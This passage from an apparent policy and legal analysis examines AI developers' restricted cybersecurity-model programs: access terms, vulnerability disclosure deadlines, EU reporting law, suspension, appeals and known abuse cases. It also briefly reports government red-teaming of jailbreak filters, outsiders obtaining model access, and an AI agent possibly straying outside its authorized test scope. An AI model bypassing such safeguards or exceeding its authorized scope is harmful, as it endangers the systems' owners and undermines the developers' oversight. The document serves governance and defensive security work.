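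The file would be valuable to a thief, so the firm should divide it. One part, ready to send to a developer, can hold the request IDs, times, model names and a redacted authorization letter. The other, encrypted and open to only a few people, can hold the exploits and the bank's technical details. OpenAI tells participants who contact its support team not to send exploit targets or confidential client data unless it specifically instructs them to do so through an approved channel. The firm's contract with the bank should specify what the firm may show a developer during an inquiry. Without this term, the firm might have to choose between breaking confidentiality and losing access.

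Neither company publishes a retention period for these records. The firm should keep the letter, scope and user list for as long as someone could bring a claim over the test, because the addendum sets no time limit on the duty to cover OpenAI's costs. It can delete working exploits and passwords once the bank has confirmed its fixes, keeping a note of who deleted them and when.

### Who checks the developers

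Outside checks on the developers cover their security and filters, but apparently not how they run these programs. The auditors' reports that OpenAI offers customers cover its security policies and controls. An eligible customer can see from Anthropic's optional access logs when someone viewed its data, but not whether Anthropic judged that data correctly or treated another participant the same way.

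Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from bypassing a model's safeguards. Two government bodies, the UK institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found a range of vulnerabilities before and after release, which Anthropic used to strengthen the filters. This was a serious outside test, but it covered older models and filters against jailbreaks. It did not cover which applicants Anthropic approves, which flags it investigates or whom it removes.

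No independent review of those decisions appears to be public for either company. Outsiders learn of mistakes mainly when the developer or a participant discloses them. OpenAI has acknowledged one mistake on its troubleshooting page. After a technical error in verification, it removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. It apologized but did not say on the page how many accounts were affected, what the error was or how long it lasted. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain the checks behind a failed verification or override the result.

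An outside reviewer could examine a random sample of approvals, flags and removals under a confidentiality agreement, then publish only the error rates. Participants and their clients currently lack these rates, and publishing them would not reveal to attackers how the checks work.

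## Reporting the vulnerabilities that are found

When a tester at the invented firm finds a flaw in the regional bank's systems, the firm may need to tell up to four parties: the bank, the maintainers who look after the software and release its fixes, the AI developer and a government. The access terms create very few of these reporting duties.

| Recipient | Where a duty would come from | What the firm must report |
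|---|---|---|
| The system's owner, here the bank | The client contract, or a bug bounty's rules | Whatever the contract specifies, normally every weakness found |
| The software's maintainers | Usually nothing binding; disclosure policies and custom fill the gap | Nothing, unless a contract or bounty requires it |
| The AI developer | The access terms | To OpenAI, misuse of the access; neither company publishes a duty to report flaws |
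| A government | Law | In the EU, normally nothing, because the new duty falls on those who make products |

### What the access terms require

OpenAI requires immediate notice of credential misuse, but its addendum contains no general duty to report the flaws a participant discovers to OpenAI or anyone else. It mentions responsible disclosure only as a permitted activity. A firm that never told the maintainers about a flaw would probably not be in breach.

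On its CVP help page, Anthropic likewise permits coordinated disclosure without requiring it. It counts disclosure as internal use if the participant does it independently, "within the program's rules", and not for a client. "The program" could mean the CVP or the bug bounty mentioned in the same sentence. If the invented firm finds a flaw in someone else's software during the bank's test, reporting it to the maintainers may count as part of the client service rather than as independent disclosure. Anthropic is unlikely to object, but the firm could remove the doubt by describing such reports when it registers the service.

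The developer's stored logs may already contain a record of the flaw. That does not count as a report, since neither company promises to search the logs for participants' discoveries and pass them on.

### What Glasswing partners had to share

The launch terms for Anthropic's restricted program were loose. *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that partners would share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic set a deadline only for itself, promising to report publicly within 90 days of the 7 April launch, by 6 July. It published a first update on 22 May.

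The early rules restricted sharing of findings more than they required it. According to Quartz (2026), partners originally had to keep their findings inside the program. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports criticism that this could leave smaller organizations open to attack. The restriction presumably had exceptions, because Anthropic wanted partners to secure open-source software, which is hard to do without telling its maintainers about the flaws.

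When Anthropic loosened the rules in May, it required partners who share findings with regulators, maintainers or the public to follow responsible-disclosure norms, but it did not require them to share. Any duty to report flaws by a deadline would have to be in the unpublished agreements.

### The developers' policies for flaws they find themselves

Both companies also search other people's software for flaws, and each has a public policy for reporting what it finds. Neither policy binds participants. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws Anthropic discovers in open-source software, or in closed-source software it is authorized to test. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers OpenAI's own discoveries and expressly creates no contract or rights. The invented firm can borrow from either when it writes its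 own policy.

For flaws it reports before 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish after 90 days. Its deadlines for later reports, shown in the table, are much shorter.

| Situation | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for publication | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner | None; usually waits for the maintainer's consent |
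| Maintainer is working on a fix | May add 14 days on request | No fixed rule |
| Attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |
| Maintainer does not reply | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline | May publish, or tell bodies such as the US agency CISA |
| Full technical details | Generally 30 days after a patch | No fixed wait |

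Anthropic's deadlines are targets, and it may depart from them for a compelling security reason, when a fix is unusually complex, or when the same mistake affects many projects. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about a flaw's severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view, which can move the flaw from the 30-day group to the 45-day group. OpenAI keeps even more discretion. It may publish if it thinks a maintainer has not acted diligently, or to protect itself, its users or the public interest.

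In June, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline in Anthropic's earlier policy without Anthropic revealing them. Garrity also saw a contradiction between publishing details as soon as a patch appears and waiting 45 days after the patch. The new policy has the same two-part structure, with a 30-day wait. It most likely means that Anthropic announces the flaw when the patch comes out and holds back the details an attacker would need, but the policy would be clearer if it explained this.

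### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a European Union law on the security of hardware and software products. Most of it applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. They apply to manufacturers, who must report two kinds of event: attackers actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and a severe incident affecting the product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting gives these deadlines:

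- **24 hours** after becoming aware of the event: an early warning.
- **72 hours** after becoming aware: a full notification. The two periods start together, so this leaves 48 hours after the first deadline.
- **14 days** after a fix or other corrective measure is available: a final report on an exploited vulnerability. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month.

The definition of an actively exploited vulnerability excludes ordinary penetration testing. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the definition, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. The invented firm's testers are not malicious and have the bank's permission, so breaking into the bank's server does not trigger the duty to report. Discovering a dangerous flaw that no attacker has used does not trigger it either.

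Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* reproduces the definition of a manufacturer, which covers anyone who markets a product under their own name, even free of charge. The firm is not a manufacturer when it tests a client's systems, but it could be one if it also sold a scanning tool in the EU. A bank that offers customers a mobile app in the EU might be one too.

Many open-source maintainers are exempt from the reporting duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024) does not count supplying open-source software as commercial activity if the supplier makes no money from it, and it does not cover people who only contribute code to someone else's project. Foundations and companies that give sustained support to commercially important projects are "stewards" with lighter duties. Stewards must report to the extent that they are involved in a product's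 development, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer must report even if it sold the product before the law applied and no longer supports it. The manufacturer does not have to search its old products for problems, because the duty depends on what it knows. Manufacturers can also report voluntarily when they are unsure whether they have to report an event.

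Manufacturers file through a single online platform, which was running by mid-September according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The report goes to ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The recipients are authorities, although Brombach calls this publishing "a public report", and ENISA describes measures to keep the reports confidential. A manufacturer can therefore meet the 24-hour deadline without revealing the flaw to attackers.

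### One flaw, day by day

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026 a tester finds a serious flaw in an open-source library that reads uploaded documents. Unpaid volunteers maintain the library. The bank uses it in a document portal bought from a software vendor, which also sells the portal in the EU.

The firm's contract requires it to tell the bank about serious flaws within a day. It also lets the firm report flaws in other people's software, as long as it does not name the bank. The firm's disclosure policy follows the 90-day custom and borrows the 15-day escalation and 14-day extension from Anthropic. If no attacker is known to be using the flaw, the dates are as follows.

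| Date | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December | The tester reproduces the flaw by hand, and the firm tells the bank | Client contract |
| 8 December | The firm privately tells the volunteers and the portal's vendor, and sends the volunteers a proposed patch | The firm's policy |
| 23 December | If the volunteers have not replied, the firm asks an outside coordinator to help reach them | The firm's policy |
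| 4 January 2027 | The volunteers release a patch, and the firm tells the bank to get the vendor's update | Client contract |
| 18 February | The firm publishes full technical details, 45 days after the patch | Custom |
| 8 March | If there is still no patch, the 90 days end and the firm publishes a warning | The firm's policy |
| 22 March | The latest date for that warning, if the volunteers are making progress and ask for more time | The firm's policy |

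The firm never has to report the flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic or a government. Before sending the report on 8 December, it should read the project's reporting rules, which may not allow a private report. Since 26 October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public posts, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). If the library had the same rule and the flaw were of low or medium severity, reporting it would make it public, so the firm would first need to help the bank protect itself.

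Suppose instead that on Thursday 10 December a tester sees in the bank's logs that a stranger has used the flaw to enter the live portal. The firm tells the bank at once. With the bank's agreement, the firm sends the evidence to the vendor at 10:00 and warns the volunteers that attackers are already using the flaw.

The vendor is a manufacturer under the CRA and now has reliable evidence of exploitation. Its early warning is due by 10:00 on Friday 11 December and its full notification by 10:00 on Sunday 13 December. If it has a fix ready on 15 December, its final report is due by 29 December. The volunteers have no such duty if they earn nothing from the library. If the firm follows Anthropic's seven-day target, it publishes a warning and any known workaround by 17 December, or by 24 December if the volunteers are close to a fix and ask for more time.

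The firm still has no duty under the CRA, but it should record when it sent the vendor the evidence, because that may determine when the vendor's reporting period began. The bank may have to notify its financial regulators under other laws. The firm's contract should also cover the possibility that the bank refuses to let anyone else know. Without an exception for active attacks, a confidentiality clause could stop the firm from warning the vendor while the same attackers break into other customers' portals.

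### How many reported flaws get fixed

The volunteers in this example receive one report with a patch attached. Maintainers of popular projects now receive far more. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) says that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic gave the same total when it expanded the program in June (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). There is no public count of how many flaws the partners reported or fixed.

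Some organizations with their own engineers fixed their software quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity. Some asked it to slow down. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but when it reported this, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 it had disclosed. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases.

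Anthropic runs a public dashboard and ledger for its own search of open-source software, which is separate from the partners' work. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates the models produced | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
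| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a harsher account. Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, 15 more than in early September, while the number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) puts the ledger's total at 7,349 entries and breaks down the rest: 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn.

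KIberblick, a German news site, compared the two sets of figures and found that they count different things. The 629 are flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 are entries whose ledger status is "fixed". Some of the difference may come from patches that Anthropic has not yet made public. The 217 fixes are about 0.6 percent of all candidates, but maintainers cannot fix what nobody has reported to them. The 629 patches are 12 percent of the reported findings, which is a fairer measure of repair but still low.

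VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity instead treats duplicates as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic waited. The duplicates still reflect badly on Anthropic, which acknowledges that many of them had already gone to maintainers, who therefore had to read about the same bug more than once.

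The quality of the reports is also disputed. Anthropic's 94.2 percent true-positive rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves.

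Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counts as published, nine still awaited assessment. Of the other 25, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and 19 were not vulnerabilities, so about three-quarters of the assessed reports were wrong. One project is a small sample, and curl may have fewer flaws left to find than most projects. The result still shows that the 94.2 percent figure is a poor guide to what a maintainer will receive without prior review.

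### Fixed deadlines and repair capacity

A publication deadline gives a maintainer a reason to act and sets a date for telling users about the vulnerability. It works best on a vendor that has engineers but would rather not spend money on a fix. It works less well on a volunteer project, which may want to fix everything and still run out of time.

If a project receives 45 genuine reports on the same day and can fix three a week, an invented rate, it will need 15 weeks to fix them all. With a shorter deadline, some of the vulnerabilities would still be unfixed when it expired.

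| Deadline | Fixed in time | Still unfixed at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12 | 33 |
| 45 days | 19 | 26 |
| 90 days | 38 | 7 |

If the finder publishes on day 30, attackers learn of 33 flaws that users cannot yet patch. Users could switch off the affected features, but only if they hear the warning and can manage without them.

The argument for short deadlines is that secrecy now protects users less. In June Anthropic expected rival developers to match Mythos within about six to twelve months, so an attacker might soon find the same flaws without reading any announcement. This seems to have happened rarely so far. VulnCheck's Garrity traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. However, attackers may have exploited others unnoticed, and the count cannot include flaws that are still secret.

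Anthropic tries to avoid overloading maintainers by agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports. This makes a 30-day deadline more realistic, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic sends the report. In the example, it could send 12 reports every 30 days, and the project would fix each batch in time, but the maintainers would not hear about the last nine flaws for 90 days. Anthropic confirms that it already knows of real flaws it has not reported for lack of capacity. Outsiders can measure part of this wait using the ledger, where Anthropic publishes a dated hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report. They can later check the details against the hash.

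For volunteer projects, the customary 90-day deadline seems safer than Anthropic's new 30-day target, provided it drops to about a week when attackers are using the flaw. A shorter deadline is reasonable for a vendor with paid security staff. The hypothetical firm can also save maintainers time by confirming each flaw by hand, merging duplicates and attaching a tested patch.

Having more people to do the repairs would help more than any change to the deadlines. On 25 June about 20 organizations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a Linux Foundation project that *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects. Akrites also gives those projects a single disclosure process, which could spare maintainers from having to follow each finder's rules and dates.

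## How access is narrowed, suspended or ended

Participants lose access automatically because of a setting or a seat count, for a breach named in the terms, or because the developer decides they should. They need to know the reason, because an administrator can correct a seat count in minutes but may be unable to answer a suspicion that nobody has explained.

### Automatic losses

| Trigger | What stops | What brings it back |
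|---|---|---|
| More than 75 seats in CVP Red Team Access | CVP access in every workspace | Getting back within the limit |
| A CVP workspace does not meet its tier's settings | CVP access in that workspace | Correcting the settings |
| An individual turns off Advanced Account Security or has no qualifying hardware key | Daybreak approval | Fixing the setup, repeating identity verification and passing a new review |
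| An individual's plan no longer qualifies | Daybreak approval | Fixing the plan and passing a new review |
| Suspicious API traffic exceeds OpenAI's thresholds | Access for one user or the whole organization | OpenAI calls the loss temporary |
| OpenAI retires GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 | API access to that model | Nothing; participants must move to another approved model |

An individual who loses Daybreak access keeps the ChatGPT account and its chats. Registering a new key does not restore the approval, and OpenAI warns that a new application may fail. If someone has only lost a key, starting account recovery does not in itself end Daybreak access. Anyone who has to use a recovery key must wait 48 hours to complete the recovery, a delay that a spare registered key would avoid.

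The traffic thresholds matter more to the invented firm. OpenAI says in its developer documentation that it may cut off an entire organization that doesn't label each request with a safety identifier, a code showing which user sent it. Without these codes, one tester's suspicious session could stop all 70 testers, when OpenAI might otherwise cut off only that tester.

The codes carry a risk because OpenAI completely blocks an identifier when it is highly confident of a violation, and it currently has no way to unblock one, according to its *Safety checks*. OpenAI describes this block for GPT-5 requests, so it is unclear whether testers using newer models face it too.

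### Breaches that the terms name

Under OpenAI's addendum, a participant breaches the terms by giving false answers, failing to report changes to its answers, sharing credentials, selling the capabilities without consent or using them for unapproved work. OpenAI classes only the first two as material breaches, and they count as material breaches of the main contract too. Under the May 2025 Services Agreement, either side may end the whole contract if the other does not fix a material breach within 30 days of written notice. A firm that leaves an answer about Daybreak out of date could therefore lose its ordinary OpenAI service as well. If it had promised a minimum spend, the unpaid part would then fall due immediately.

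The clearest ground Anthropic names for limiting or ending access is serving customers without approval. A security firm could do this by accident if it has registered only penetration testing and a bank it works for asks for help with a live break-in. Incident response is a different service and needs its own approval.

Anthropic also forbids getting around a ban by opening a new account, using another existing account or giving access to a banned person. If Anthropic banned a tester, a colleague who lent that tester a login would commit a new violation.

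### Discretion, and what it adds to the ordinary contracts

The addendum lets OpenAI take "any action it deems necessary, in its sole discretion" to protect its services or its business, even if the participant has done nothing wrong. Read literally, the reference to "its business" would let OpenAI end a firm's access because the firm had attracted bad publicity.

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw CVP access at any time at its sole discretion, but only "if we see activity that violates our policies". This condition restricts Anthropic less than its wording suggests, because Anthropic decides what it has seen, and its Usage Policy lets it limit, suspend or terminate any customer's access on suspicion alone.

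Neither company defines what it means to narrow access. OpenAI can attach new conditions or limits to continued use. Anthropic could presumably move the firm from Red Team to Defense Access, or withdraw the firm's approval for client work without changing the rest of its access.

Both companies' ordinary contracts are more specific than the program terms. The table compares the program terms with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement.

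| Document | Main grounds | Notice | Duty to restore access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak addendum | Whatever OpenAI deems necessary | None promised | None |
| OpenAI's Services Agreement | Suspension for a legal duty, a violation or a "Security Emergency"; termination for an uncured material breach or insolvency | Reasonable efforts before suspension, with exceptions | Reasonable efforts, once the customer has fixed the problem |
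| CVP help page | Activity that violates Anthropic's policies | None promised | None |
| Anthropic's Commercial Terms | Suspension for a reasonable belief in a violation or a threat to the service, among other grounds; termination for any reason | Reasonable efforts for suspension; 30 days for most terminations | Reasonable efforts, where the problem is curable |

OpenAI's program adds the most. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI must try to tailor a suspension narrowly to the emergency. If a single user causes the problem, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that user, and can act itself if the customer doesn't do so promptly. The addendum includes neither provision. A participant could argue that these duties still apply because the addendum is part of the Services Agreement, but OpenAI would answer that "any action" includes a suspension that skips them. ConductAtlas records the same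 three broad grounds for suspension in the current edition, dated 1 January 2026.

The ordinary contract already defines a Security Emergency broadly enough to cover most exploit development. The definition includes use that could reasonably result in a security risk, a credible risk of harm, or liability, among other things.

Anthropic's program adds less, since its ordinary contract already lets it suspend access on a reasonable belief and end the contract on 30 days' notice. Individuals on consumer plans have even weaker protection, because the clause in ConductAtlas' *Claude.ai Terms of Service* allows Anthropic to suspend or terminate access for any reason. Anthropic promises only to "endeavor" to give advance notice, and may skip it to prevent harm.

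### What a violation could cost

Suppose the firm has paid OpenAI $120,000 over the past year, including $20,000 for unused credit. One of the firm's testers then uses Daybreak to attack the company that prints the bank's statements, without that company's permission. OpenAI ends the firm's access, and the printing company wins $1 million from OpenAI.

The addendum lets OpenAI end Daybreak access without refunding the firm's $20,000. If OpenAI ended only that access, the firm could presumably spend the credit on ordinary models.

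The addendum's indemnity covers third-party claims over such violations, so the firm must defend OpenAI against the printing company and pay the $1 million.

The addendum also removes the usual limits on the firm's liability. The usual cap is what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, here $120,000. The May 2025 contract already exempted indemnities from that cap, so the firm would have owed the $1 million anyway. The change matters more for OpenAI's own losses. If OpenAI spent $300,000 investigating the attack and could recover that sum as damages, the cap would normally limit what the firm owed for it to $120,000. Under the addendum, the firm could owe all $300,000, for a total of $1.3 million.

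If OpenAI suspended the firm by mistake and the bank refused to pay for the unfinished test, the contract would normally exclude OpenAI's liability for the firm's lost profit. The exceptions include gross negligence and willful misconduct, which would be hard to prove against a company with sole discretion.

Anthropic's ordinary terms are more balanced. The customer must cover, without a cap, third-party claims over its inputs or over use that violates the Usage Policy, except to the extent that Anthropic's own misconduct or breach caused the claim. Each side's liability for most other losses is capped at 12 months' fees. Anthropic accepts no liability for what a customer loses through a suspension. The unpublished CVP terms could change any of this.

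### Blocked requests and findings of misuse

A provider can block a request without finding that the person or organization that sent it has misused the service. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. Anthropic takes the same position on blocks.

OpenAI's "cyber_policy" error code may appear either when a safeguard stops a single request or when OpenAI has temporarily revoked access. A tester who sees it can check which has happened by sending a plainly harmless request to the same model. If that request fails with the same code, the account has probably lost access.

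The routes for contesting each are different.

| Event | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked request | Support, with the exact message, model, time, request ID and a redacted description | The false-positive form linked in the approval notice |
| Warning about misuse | The appeal link in the warning email | No separate CVP route on the help page |
| Suspended or banned account | The appeal link in the email, or a public appeal form | An account-ban appeal form |

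Before reporting a block, the firm should check that it is using the approved organization and that the work falls within its tier. In ChatGPT and similar products, a user can also click the thumbs-down button, but OpenAI cautions that this does not immediately remove checks on the account. In its September approval notice, Anthropic promises that its team will review the specific block.

A warning needs a quicker response than a block. According to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, continued violations can lead to permanent deactivation. An appeal against deactivation should include the user and organization IDs, the context and any steps taken to fix the problem. If the firm suspects credential theft, OpenAI also asks for the suspected dates.

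### Reapplying, and what nobody promises

Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days, but its help page does not extend that rule to participants who have been removed. A removed participant should ask Anthropic before reapplying, because applying from a new organization could look like evading a ban.

At OpenAI, a person who fails identity verification may get another attempt, but approval is not guaranteed. OpenAI's support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or explain the checks behind it. This applies even when OpenAI caused the problem. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, users reported failing the repeat check after OpenAI's technical error in August. Organizations can ask their account team to confirm their eligibility, but OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee Daybreak access.

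A participant who wants to contest a removal has few promises to rely on.

| Protection | Daybreak | CVP | The ordinary contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None promised | None promised | Reasonable efforts for a suspension |
| Reasons | None promised | None promised | Anthropic must describe the breach if it ends the contract for one |
| Deadline for a decision | None published | None published | None for suspensions |
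| Independent appeal | None | None published | Arbitration |

Developers may still give notice and reasons in practice. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI tells individuals to read their revocation notices for the requirement they no longer meet. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, an article on the developer site DEV, quotes a page on which Anthropic promises a warning before suspension, but only in the context of content reports and moderation. Elsewhere Anthropic says that it "may" warn.

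The reply to an appeal may also omit the reasons. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer describes receiving a cyber abuse warning after using OpenAI's coding tool on their own application. The reply to their appeal didn't identify the prompt or policy at issue. This is one person's unconfirmed account, but OpenAI's published terms would not have required a fuller answer.

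OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible". Anthropic warns of slower replies than normal in its *Account Ban Appeal* form.

Arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides instead of a court, is independent but far too slow for a two-week test. Anthropic's contract requires up to 45 days of informal talks first, and OpenAI's requires up to 60. An arbitrator might also have little to review when the contract leaves a decision to OpenAI's sole discretion.

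A court order could be faster, and Anthropic's terms let either side seek one. OpenAI's exception for court orders is for stopping abuse of its services and infringement of intellectual property, so it helps OpenAI cut off a customer but probably does not help a customer regain access.

### A suspension in the middle of the bank's test

The bank's letter allows the invented firm to attack the staging server from 1 to 12 December. At 14:00 on Wednesday 9 December, every request from the firm's CVP Red Team workspace starts to fail. The firm has just over three days left and an agent partway through an exploit. It should work through these steps:

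1. Preserve the records. Save the error messages, request IDs, times, agent instructions, run logs and current user list before anyone changes a setting. Anthropic may delete its own copy after 30 days. If there is any sign that the agent has left the scope, stop it before saving anything.
2. Stop the running agents. An agent that loses its model may leave a scanner running or an open connection to the bank. A tester should close these by hand, list every file and test account the agent created on the server, and remove what the firm no longer needs.
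3. Tell the bank the same afternoon. The bank needs to know what state the server is in, which tests are incomplete and whether stolen credentials might explain the suspension. The firm should not guess at a reason it does not have.
4. Identify the ground. An administrator checks the seat count, the workspace settings and the inboxes of the people named in the application. If a new employee took the 76th seat that morning, the firm has its answer.
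5. Correct the problem or contest the decision. The firm can remove the extra user at once. If Anthropic suspects misuse, the firm should send the request IDs and a redacted copy of the bank's letter, as far as its contract with the bank allows, and ask for a person to review them. If a tester really did go out of scope, the firm should admit it and explain what it has changed.
6. Finish by other means. Testers can continue by hand with conventional tools, and use a generally available model for tasks its safeguards allow, if Anthropic has withdrawn only the CVP.

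A tester who carried on from a personal account would make matters worse, because they might be evading a ban and would be sending the bank's data through an account that neither the bank nor Anthropic had approved for the work. To move the test to Daybreak, the firm would need admission to OpenAI's partner program and the bank's agreement that a second developer may handle its data. Even with both, the firm should find out why Anthropic objected before giving the same task to another model.

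If the work runs past 12 December, the firm needs a new letter from the bank, because a suspension does not extend the authorization. The client contract could state that if a developer withdraws access, the firm has a right to extra days and will finish an agreed list of tests by hand.

With OpenAI, the firm would also have to consider what happens to the bank's data afterwards. The May 2025 Services Agreement allows OpenAI to keep content it considers abusive and, after a suspension, to share information about that content where reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. If OpenAI wrongly classified the bank's test as an attack, details of the bank's weaknesses could reach outsiders, which is a good reason to contest the finding even after the test is over.

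### How much discretion the developers need

One clear reason to give developers wide discretion is that misuse can happen quickly. Both ordinary contracts allow 30 days to cure a breach, at least ten times as long as Hacktron's researchers needed to break into OpenAI's systems. If a developer had to give notice and hear a defense before acting, a thief could finish the theft first.

The need to act quickly justifies suspending access first and investigating afterwards. It does not justify everything in OpenAI's clause, because OpenAI's ordinary contract already allows suspension without prior notice where reasonably necessary. It also does not justify denying a participant the right to reasons a week later, when the danger has passed.

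A better argument for silence is that it protects detection methods, since an attacker who learned which prompt had triggered a suspension could reword it. But a developer could disclose a general category, such as suspected stolen credentials or a target outside the authorized systems, without revealing much about its methods. OpenAI evidently accepts that some participants can have more detail than that, since its Private Safety Processing is designed to send the customer a full alert.

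The case against wide discretion depends on how much a defender needs the access. A testing firm that loses Daybreak Red loses much of the help it gets from the models, since the general model completed almost none of the advanced requests in OpenAI's launch test. Its testers can still work by hand, so the usual result is a late or less thorough report. A hospital's security team that lost access while attackers were inside its network could suffer much more, and restoring the account a week later would not help.

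Developers are also likely to make mistakes if they act on automated flags alone, because most flagged accounts may belong to honest users. A firm approved by two developers is less likely to be left without access by such a mistake, but few small firms will want to pay for both and meet two sets of conditions.

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep the power to suspend access immediately and still promise to tell the organization the category of reason the same day, have a person decide the case within two working days, and have someone else review that decision. At the flag rate in the earlier illustration, a program with 2,000 organizations would have about 49 cases a year, or roughly one a week. The developers could handle that many, and an honest firm would have a chance of getting its access back before a two-week test ended.

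## What is publicly known about enforcement and abuse

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have publicly identified an approved participant that misused its access. The known events are mostly of three other kinds: outsiders gained access, OpenAI removed approvals after its own error, and a US government order cut off users' access to two models.

| Kind of event | Known cases | Who was responsible |
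|---|---|---|
| Abuse by an approved participant | None found | Not applicable |
| Use by outsiders who obtained access | A private online group used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 | The group, apparently with help from a contractor's employee |
| Enforcement of eligibility rules | OpenAI removed some individual Daybreak Blue approvals after a verification error | OpenAI, by its own account |
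| Withdrawal unrelated to conduct | Users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including parts of the NSA, lost access in June 2026 | The US government, which restricted the models |

Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI does not belong in the first row, because OpenAI accepted it as bug bounty work and paid for it.

### The search for an abusive participant

Both developers publish threat reports describing misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, which includes nearly five months of Project Glasswing and the single-level CVP, but none of the three-tier program that began in October. In its cyber, surveillance and fraud cases, Anthropic does not identify any abuser as a participant in Project Glasswing or the CVP. It says how many accounts it banned in some cases, such as 16 in one Iranian operation, but not how many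 participants it has suspended.

OpenAI's reports provide less evidence. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's February report, lists case studies of scams, covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting". OpenAI had started its trusted access pilot only that month, so there was little time for abuse by a participant to appear in the report. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticized the United States, an activity with no evident link to security testing.

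The statement that no case is known is based on these threat reports, the programs' help pages and press coverage. The companies also publish system cards, risk reports and transparency pages, any of which could mention a removal or give a count. The lack of a known case does not show that no participant has ever abused the access.

Anthropic comes closest to ruling out abuse for its strongest models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the period, and the only misuse case involving either family was about distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. This explains the finding well for ordinary customers, but less well for approved participants, because Anthropic deliberately loosens their safeguards.

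The statement also leaves out much of the CVP, which launched with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found attackers using Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models in all of its cyber cases, but it does not say whether any of the attackers' accounts had program approval.

A larger count comes from Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), according to which Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The most common use was building offensive tools, which involved 67.3 percent of the accounts, or about 560. Glasswing and the CVP both began in April 2026, so none of these accounts belonged to a participant in either program when Anthropic banned them.

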